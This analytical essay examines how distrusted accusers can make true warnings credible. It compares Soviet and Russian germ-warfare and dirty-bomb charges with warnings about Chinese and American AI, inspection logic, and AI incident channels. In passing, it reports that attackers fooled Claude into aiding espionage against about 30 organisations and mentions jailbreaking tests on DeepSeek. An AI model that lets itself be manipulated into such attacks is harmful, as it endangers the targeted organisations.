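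Safety advocates have faced a similar accusation at home. In October 2025 David Sacks and senior OpenAI executive Jason Kwon suggested that some advocates were acting for themselves or for billionaire backers. Safety groups replied that Silicon Valley was trying to intimidate its critics, according to *Silicon Valley scares AI security advocates*, a version of a TechCrunch article. Like claims of foreign control, this accusation about domestic money encouraged the public to judge a warning by who paid for it.

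#### China's version of the charge

Chinese state media say much the same about Americans who warn of Chinese AI. *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (People's Daily, June 2026) accused the United States of hyping a "China AI threat". Its main evidence was a real investigation by Taylor Lorenz in the American magazine *Wired*. Lorenz had found that Build American AI, a non-profit linked to a political fund with technology industry backers, was paying social media personalities to promote AI and "stoke fears about China". She wrote that many viewers probably did not know they were watching political messages from companies.

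This was a hidden campaign to spread fear of a rival's AI, so it was closer to an active measure than anything in the Sanders case. But American investors and executives funded it, not an intelligence service, and People's Daily presented it as part of a story about official American policy. Lorenz's findings do not show that the US government ran the campaign or that the government's own warnings are false. CAISI's jailbreaking results, for example, do not depend on what anyone paid an influencer to say.

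### Is there an AI version of the AIDS campaign?

The closest public case, though not a very close one, dates from June 2026. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The first probably belonged to a private company working for Chinese provincial governments. Its staff posed as ordinary Americans and posted comments and cartoons blaming data centres for raising household electricity bills. They often linked to genuine news stories about power prices.

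The second group mostly attacked American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI connected it to fake accounts on the social network X whose supposed owners complained that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. OpenAI says these claims were entirely false. These claims come closest to the KGB's method because the operators invented a harm and attributed it to an American institution. But a data leak is much less serious than a plague, and nobody in either group is known to have spread stories about AI weapons or AI escaping human control.

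Hardly anyone saw the posts. OpenAI put both operations in the lowest category of a scale for measuring influence campaigns, because they stayed on one platform and did not spread beyond their own accounts. The AIDS story, by contrast, reached newspapers around the world and American television news. Exposing the campaign may have had more effect than the campaign itself. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, expected the findings to strengthen Republican claims of foreign meddling, although OpenAI had found no sign that the operation shifted opinion.

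OpenAI investigated the second operation but was also a target of it, and it wants to build more data centres. It published screenshots and explained how it linked the accounts, so readers do not have to rely only on its word. Its judgement that the posts failed is also believable, because a company looking for sympathy might have exaggerated their reach.

Other recent operations used methods similar to the KGB's, but to promote geopolitical messages rather than warnings about AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes Russian and Iranian operations that created fake journalists and a fake think tank. Two months earlier, OpenAI had exposed a Russian-run "expert community" that published copied and misattributed academic work, along with an index of national sovereignty that flattered Russia. Borrowed scientific authority had also helped the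 AIDS story. DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) finds that AI can make influence campaigns larger and better, but that it remains unclear whether they change public opinion.

A campaign like the one about AIDS, but about an invented AI catastrophe, could exist undetected. OpenAI can see how people use its own models, but not what they write by hand or with other software, and it notes that a Chinese strategy for covert operations emphasises running Chinese models locally. The earliest known document showing the KGB directing the AIDS campaign became public only decades later. But the KGB wanted its story to be noticed, and the State Department was collecting examples of it within a few years. A successful campaign about AI would probably have left similar traces in the press.

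### How AI warnings differ from germ-warfare charges

General warnings about AI are often forecasts of what future systems could do, whereas germ-warfare charges usually concern a hidden fact, such as what scientists are doing in a particular building. As with nuclear winter, nobody can settle these forecasts by searching a rival's territory. This makes the warnings easier to misuse, because a speaker who exaggerates may never be clearly proven wrong, and easier to dismiss, because an opponent can always call them speculation.

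But a forecast that advanced AI might escape human control does little to discredit one particular rival, because it makes American models as worrying as Chinese ones. Someone who wants to frighten customers away from DeepSeek needs a claim about DeepSeek, and other people can test many such claims. Anyone with suitable computers can download the model and repeat a jailbreaking test. Hartford invites readers to run the model and check whether it sends any data over the internet. His test would expose a false claim that the model secretly sends data to China, although it could miss harmful behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances. In the germ-warfare cases, checking a charge usually required permission from a government that might refuse it.

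This advantage is smaller for closed models, whose developers control access. In the comparison with Kimi K3, the testers ran the American closed models with some safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer cannot do. The advantage almost disappears when the accusation is about what someone did with a model. Outsiders could not find out who attacked 30 organisations in 2025 by downloading Claude's Chinese rivals. Anthropic had the account records, and outsiders had to decide whether to trust the company, much as others had to decide whether to trust secret American evidence about yellow rain.

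Developers also warn about their own products, which has no real parallel in the biological cases. Such warnings can advertise how powerful a product is, so they do not prove that the danger is real. Anthropic's espionage report admitted that attackers had fooled Claude, but also argued that the abilities the attackers used made Claude crucial for defence. The possible commercial benefit is a good reason to discount a company's estimate of the danger, but not to conclude that there is none.

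Like biological research, AI is dual-use. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help an owner repair them or an attacker exploit them. Tests can measure what a model can do, but they reveal much less about what its developer or its government intends.

Claims about AI also go out of date unusually fast. In September 2025 CAISI found DeepSeek more expensive than a comparable American model, and seven months later it found a newer DeepSeek model cheaper on most benchmarks. Someone could quote the first result for years and still be accurate about the model CAISI tested. People judging an AI warning need to know which version of a model it concerns and when that version was last tested.

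Arguments between rivals can also distract from the danger. In July 2026 China's president, Xi Jinping, promoted a new international AI organisation while American officials attacked Chinese models. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3, WAICO and the Hugging Face incident* (2026) argued that Washington and Beijing had spent the week fighting over whose models other countries should use, when the most important news was what a model had done.

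## How can a distrusted accuser make a true warning believed?

The unreliable rival in the worked example gave 420 warnings, of which 40 were true, so a listener should put the chance that its next warning is true at about 10 per cent. The rival needs someone the listener trusts to check the warning, because repeating it or sounding more certain will not help.

### What an inspector adds

Suppose an inspector confirms 90 per cent of real dangers and mistakenly confirms 5 per cent of unreal ones. Checking all 420 warnings, the inspector would confirm 36 of the 40 true ones and 19 of the 380 false ones. Since 36 of the 55 confirmed warnings would be true, a confirmation raises belief in a warning from 10 to about 65 per cent. If the inspector finds nothing, belief falls to about 1 per cent. After a first confirmation, a second from an equally accurate inspector working independently would raise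 belief from about 65 to 97 per cent.

All this assumes that the listener trusts the inspector. If the listener thinks there is an even chance that the accuser controls the inspector, who would then confirm anything, a confirmation raises belief from 10 to only 16 per cent. The commission that toured the alleged germ-warfare sites in 1952 had this problem because the accusers had chosen it.

A confirmation loses much less value when the listener suspects the inspector of favouring the accused rather than the accuser. If the listener sees an even chance that the inspector would clear the accused whatever the evidence, a confirmation still raises belief to 65 per cent, because an inspector biased in that way would never have given one. A clean result becomes less informative and lowers belief only to about 6 per cent. An accuser with a true charge can therefore gain by letting the accused's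 friends help choose the inspectors. The risk is that the inspectors will hide what they find, and in this example the chance that a real danger gets confirmed falls from 90 to 45 per cent.

### The search for a "dirty bomb"

On 24 October 2022, Russia sent the Security Council its complaint about biological laboratories and also wrote to the UN about a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive laced with radioactive material. It said two nuclear sites in Ukraine might be involved. Ukraine asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, to inspect. On 27 October, President Vladimir Putin also urged the agency to inspect, according to Interfax's *IAEA inspection finds no sign of unregistered nuclear activity*.

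By 3 November inspectors had finished work at three places Russia had mentioned: a nuclear research institute in Kyiv, a mining and processing plant in Zhovti Vody and a machine-building plant in Dnipro. The agency announced that its inspectors had received "unfettered access" (IAEA (2022)). They concentrated on shielded containers and hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material. They also took samples for laboratories outside Ukraine.

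The IAEA published the results in *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2023). The laboratories found only traces of nuclear material in the samples from Kyiv, and these matched earlier samples and the institute's declared work. They found only natural uranium in the samples from Zhovti Vody and nothing radioactive in those from Dnipro. None of the samples contained high explosives.

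The inspectors could move quickly because Ukraine had accepted the agency's inspections in 1998 and wider access in 2006, as the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2022) explains. Nobody had to negotiate who would go or what they could see. There was no similar arrangement for checking the biological complaint made the same day, because the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectors.

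A month later Russia proposed that BWC members develop procedures for investigating complaints to the Security Council. The idea was sensible, but Sundelson and colleagues point out that accepting it could have seemed to legitimise Russia's charges, while rejecting it would have angered Russia and made agreement on other matters harder. Distrust of an accuser can therefore also delay the creation of procedures for checking its charges.

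#### Whom did the inspection convince?

On 17 November the agency's 35-member board welcomed the finding in a resolution. Twenty-four members voted for it, Russia and China voted against, and seven abstained, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *IAEA does not find evidence of ‘dirty bombs’ in Ukraine* (2022). The vote is a poor measure of how many members believed the finding, because the resolution also told Russia to stop its actions against Ukrainian nuclear facilities. Many of the 24 had probably disbelieved the charge from the start, but after the inspection they could cite measurements as well as Ukraine's word.

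Russia's response hardened over nine days. On 9 November a Russian delegate said that Moscow respected the agency's professionalism, but that Ukraine could make a bomb elsewhere and the inspections were "only the beginning" (TASS's *Russia urges IAEA to continue ‘dirty bomb’-related inspections*). On 15 November its ambassador in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, said that two inspectors had spent a few hours on the visits and that Russia would wait for the sample results (TASS's *Russia to wait for results of IAEA’s samples taken in Ukraine*). Three days later, before the laboratory work was finished, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said there were probably "no grounds to be satisfied" with the agency's work (The Jerusalem Post, 2022).

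The point about other sites was fair, because finding nothing at three sites could not rule out a dirty bomb elsewhere. Such a bomb does not need material from a nuclear plant, and Ukraine had told the agency that about 5,000 radioactive sources were in use in the country in medicine, industry and research, though only a fraction were highly dangerous. But Russia had chosen which sites to name, so finding nothing there should have reduced confidence in any information it had about others.

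Russia has since made similar charges. In June 2023 its foreign intelligence chief, Sergei Naryshkin, said Ukraine had secretly moved irradiated fuel from its Rivne nuclear plant. He again said he hoped the IAEA would investigate, and again gave no documents (Cyprus Mail's *Russian spy chief flags suspicious Ukrainian nuclear activity* (2023)). In February 2026 a Russian intelligence service accused Britain and France of considering giving Ukraine nuclear weapons, and Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said the plans involved "at minimum, a dirty bomb".

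Liang (2026), in *Russia Concocts Fresh Ukrainian Bomb Claims*, observes that cabinet ministers promoted the 2022 charge, but the most senior officials did not take up the new one. Perhaps they had learned that it would not persuade anyone. But Liang also notes that circumstances were different in 2022, when Russia was suffering major setbacks at the front and American officials feared that it wanted a pretext for nuclear escalation.

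### The visit to the Lugar Center

When Russia intensified its charges against the Lugar Center in 2018, Georgia had no standing inspectorate to call on, so it invited other BWC members to send people. Interested governments nominated their own experts and diplomats, and Georgia particularly welcomed biologists and virologists, according to a United Nations working paper (2018). The visitors first met as a group on the afternoon before they started.

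On 14 and 15 November, 22 experts and observers from 17 countries toured the site. They entered every area, including the rooms that a US Army research institute rented, according to Civil.ge's *Foreign Experts*. They also read documents and interviewed staff. They reported seeing nothing inconsistent with peaceful purposes. One of them describes the visit in *The Russian disinformation attack that poses a biological danger* (Lentzos, 2018).

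Russia had rejected the visit five weeks before it took place. In a memo to BWC members on 10 October, it wrote that Georgia wanted "to create an illusion of legitimacy and transparency" and that Russia saw no value in taking part in a biased event. On 22 November Zakharova said Russia was still waiting for Georgia and the United States to explain what the laboratory really did (TASS's *Russia expects US, Georgia to clarify Lugar Center’s activities*). Four years later, Russia complained at the BWC's review conference that Western countries arranged the programmes of such visits in advance.

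Russia later said it would make its own visit to the Lugar Lab only if its experts could enter all the buildings, including those under American control, and see every document they asked for (1TV's *Russian MFA*). Georgia invited Russian experts again in May 2020 (Caucasian Knot's *Georgia invites Russian experts to Lugar Lab*, 2020). A Georgian diplomat had already told a UN committee in 2018 that recognised Russian experts had visited several times and found nothing suspicious.

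Armenia's experience suggests that letting the accuser into a laboratory may not end the dispute either. Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan said that Russian specialists had entered an American-funded laboratory there in 2018 and that he thought they were convinced. The laboratories were still on the agenda when Russia's foreign minister visited Yerevan the following year (JAMnews' *Biological laboratories created by Pentagon in Armenia*). The specialists worked for a government that could decide what to say in public regardless of what they thought.

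#### Why the nuclear inspection was more convincing

Neither inspection stopped Russia's accusations. But a government with no strong view had better reasons to accept the result in Ukraine. The most important was that a strong radioactive source does not belong in a machine-building plant and an instrument can detect it, so the inspectors could check whether one was there. The Lugar Center is a public health laboratory and has legitimate reasons to hold dangerous germs, so its visitors had to judge what the staff were doing with them.

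The choice of inspectors also mattered. Georgia, the accused, invited and hosted the visitors. A suspicious government could therefore treat their clean report like the one from an inspector who might favour the accused, which lowers belief in the accusation to 6 per cent rather than 1. The IAEA had Russia on its board and worked under agreements that predated the dispute. It also had laboratory results, while the visitors to the Lugar Center relied on what they saw, read and heard.

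No international body voted on the Lugar visit, so no one can say that the visit persuaded fewer governments. Most of the governments that cared may have already disbelieved Russia.

When Russia accused Ukraine of preparing a dirty bomb, it named places and called for inspectors, as an honest accuser would. But it never said what result would make it drop the charge. An accuser that says this beforehand can be held to it, so a government that knows its charge is false has good reason to avoid committing itself.

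Inspectors also need access. Those who found Syria's undeclared chemical munitions in 2026 had to wait until the government that hid them fell.

### Evidence that outsiders can test

An accuser that can't get inspectors in can still hand over evidence, which is most convincing when the accuser could not have made or altered it. Russia's evidence from Ukrainian laboratories did not meet this standard, because Russian troops had controlled the buildings. Zanders points out that there was no secure chain of custody (a record of who had held each item since its collection) and no guarantee against tampering at the sites. A UN team would also have needed Ukraine's permission to enter territory that Russia occupied. An army that captures a suspicious laboratory would do better to seal it immediately, invite foreign specialists and give several countries a share of each sample.

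Documents can help too, if the accuser publishes them. In September 2018 Igor Giorgadze, a former Georgian security minister living in Russia, released papers that he said showed illegal medical experiments at the Lugar Center. He claimed that 73 people had died, though he later said he was relying on others' analysis of the documents. The BBC found that the papers were genuine but described a programme to treat hepatitis C with drugs that doctors use worldwide. Because the papers were public, journalists could check the charge and refute it, and they could have confirmed it if it had been true.

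Old evidence becomes less persuasive when an accuser takes it from one body to another. After the Security Council voted on Russia's complaint in 2022, several elected members said that an accuser who had failed to convince members of the Biological Weapons Convention could not simply bring the same material to the Council.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need Biological Verification and Attribution Tools to Combat Disinformation* calls for better tools for checking such charges. Tools that trace an organism to its source would have helped with Cuba's crop pests, which nobody tested, but would help much less with a dispute about why a laboratory keeps anthrax.

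### Asking before accusing

A private question gives an innocent government a chance to explain before it has to defend itself in public. It also lets third countries see whether the accuser wanted an answer. In June 2022 the United States told Russia that the documents attached to its questions were "unreadable or virtually unreadable", asked for legible copies and promised a reply within 30 days of receiving them. Russia rejected the request five days later, and the next day it demanded a formal meeting. Sending clearer copies would have taken almost no effort, though Russia may have thought that Washington was stalling. One diplomat told Zanders that Russia had no interest in getting answers.

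Private notice gives a guilty government time to hide evidence. An accuser can reduce this risk by first leaving its own evidence with a third party, or by asking for access within days. In 1972, when the BWC was new, the arms-control law expert Jozef Goldblat made the more basic objection that friendly countries hardly need a consultation procedure, and that it does not work between countries at war. Between enemies, private questions may be useful mainly for what everyone else learns from them.

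Exact wording helps both the accuser and the accused. A distrusted accuser can separate what it saw from what it infers, so that a wrong inference does not discredit the observation. Early American reports about Sverdlovsk were right about the leak but wrong about an explosion and a thousand deaths, which made them easy for sceptics to attack. The IAEA was more careful about Ukraine, reporting no sign of undeclared nuclear activity at three locations without saying that the country had no dirty bomb. An accused government should word its denials with the same care.

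### Contacts between scientists

Lentzos recommends keeping Russian and Western scientists in touch through joint projects, exchanges and informal meetings. There are precedents for such contact. In 2001 the virologist Jens Kuhn became the first Western scientist to negotiate permission to work at the heart of the former Soviet germ-weapons establishment. The World Health Organization inspects Russia's smallpox repository every two years. Lentzos suggests that Russia might even host a visit like Georgia's, to begin agreeing on standards for such visits.

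People who have worked in a laboratory know what is normal there. They can tell their own government when an accusation makes no sense or a colleague has stopped answering questions. Zanders writes that the US military's overseas disease research built trust among scientists that lasted even when diplomatic relations broke down.

Governments can end contacts between scientists or exploit them. Russia announced in 2010 that it was leaving the international science centre in Moscow, which then moved to Kazakhstan. Meetings with Soviet physicians led Matthew Meselson and other American scientists to take the tainted-meat story about Sverdlovsk seriously. A friendly scientist may be lying under orders, or may not know what the military is doing nearby. Contacts are therefore more useful for deciding what to inspect than as a substitute for inspection.

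### A price for false charges

Penalties for false charges should in theory make the remaining charges more believable. If a penalty deterred half of the unreliable rival's false warnings and none of its true ones, the chance that the next warning was true would rise from 10 per cent to 17. But if it deterred half of both kinds, the chance would stay at 10 per cent, and listeners would hear of only half as many real dangers.

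A penalty for being wrong would probably discourage honest warnings, because honest governments are often unsure. It is better to penalise conduct that an honest accuser can avoid, such as forging evidence, refusing an inspection or repeating a charge after a fair inspection has refuted it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, if a member abuses its right to demand an inspection, the treaty's executive council can consider making it pay some of the cost.

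The BWC has no equivalent. In August 2023 Russia told other members that there was no limit on how many times a country could start proceedings under Article V, and that it might do so again if it obtained new evidence. Any penalty would also require a decision that the accuser had acted in bad faith, which the accuser could block under the BWC's consensus practice.

### Zanders's proposals

Zanders addresses his advice to the European Union, which pays for laboratory projects abroad and could face allegations like those against the United States. He wants it to publish a yearly report on all this work and keep the old reports online, so that anyone can see a consistent record. He also wants member states to submit their yearly BWC declarations on time and make them public. Other countries should be briefed by the scientists who do the work, rather than the managers, and by those who receive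 the aid. The EU should also answer every specific allegation immediately, however far-fetched.

The archive is the best of these ideas because a description of a laboratory published five years before an accusation can't be an excuse invented to answer it. Briefings by working scientists would also let delegates ask questions that a diplomat could not answer.

Zanders's own account shows the limits of openness, however. Russia presented many of the Ukrainian project documents as secret even though they had already been published. When a UN official told the Security Council that the UN knew of no weapons programme in Ukraine, Russia replied that the UN was relying on Ukraine's declarations and could not verify them. Published records help people who are willing to look them up, but the records still come from the accused.

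An official who answers an allegation within the hour may get a detail wrong, deny too much, or draw attention to an obscure story. It would be safer to acknowledge the allegation quickly and give a date for the full answer. All these measures help an innocent government defend itself, so they do little for a distrusted one that has discovered a real danger.

### A secret weakness in the internet's codes

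The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI faced that second problem on 5 December 2026. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, which attackers could have used. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

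The warning gains credibility because two competitors reached similar results separately, and both moved up their own switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027, which costs money. However, both sell AI and benefit when people think it is powerful.

Britain's cybersecurity agency then confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). This support is valuable because a competent mathematician can check an argument without trusting whoever produced it, but how valuable depends on what the agency saw. The United States had briefed the agency, and a confirmation based mainly on a briefing would be closer to repeating the claim than to checking it independently.

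Officials in Moscow or Beijing have less reason to be persuaded. Britain is a close American ally, so they may think it would confirm any American claim. They might also suspect Washington of frightening other countries into adopting American standards.

If the weakness is serious enough to exploit in practice, the companies could support their warning without publishing their methods. A Russian or Chinese cryptographer could create a new key, keep the secret part and challenge the companies to work it out from the public part. Success would be hard to fake, but it would reveal which algorithm was weak and might help Russia or China attack it, so the companies might prefer experts from a neutral country as judges. If the attack is still too slow to use against real keys, the companies could demonstrate it only on shorter ones, which would be weaker evidence.

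A rival may not need to be sure the warning is true. If the loss from a broken code would be large enough, replacing old cryptography is worthwhile even for a country that is far from certain. China and Russia could also choose their own replacements. They would be acting to protect themselves, and doubtful evidence is much easier to accept for that than for punishing someone.

### Channels for AI incidents

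After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. One government could use such a channel to tell the other privately, for example, that an AI system was attacking networks on both sides, before either made a public accusation. When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

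Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. It promises shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signers set no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The agreement therefore does not include the two governments most likely to distrust each other's alerts.

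Both arrangements let a party send a warning, but neither yet gives the recipient a way to check it. The announced terms include no right to examine a model or the records of what it did, no agreed body to carry out the examination, and no duty to preserve evidence. Outside testing comes closest, but the phrase "where appropriate" allows a party to refuse it exactly when someone has made an accusation.

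Governments could add modest requirements for alerts before they agree on a body like the IAEA. They might require an alert to include technical traces that the recipient could look for in its own networks, and require the sender to keep the relevant records for a neutral laboratory to examine. The two sides would need to choose that laboratory in advance, because once one has accused the other, every candidate will look biased.
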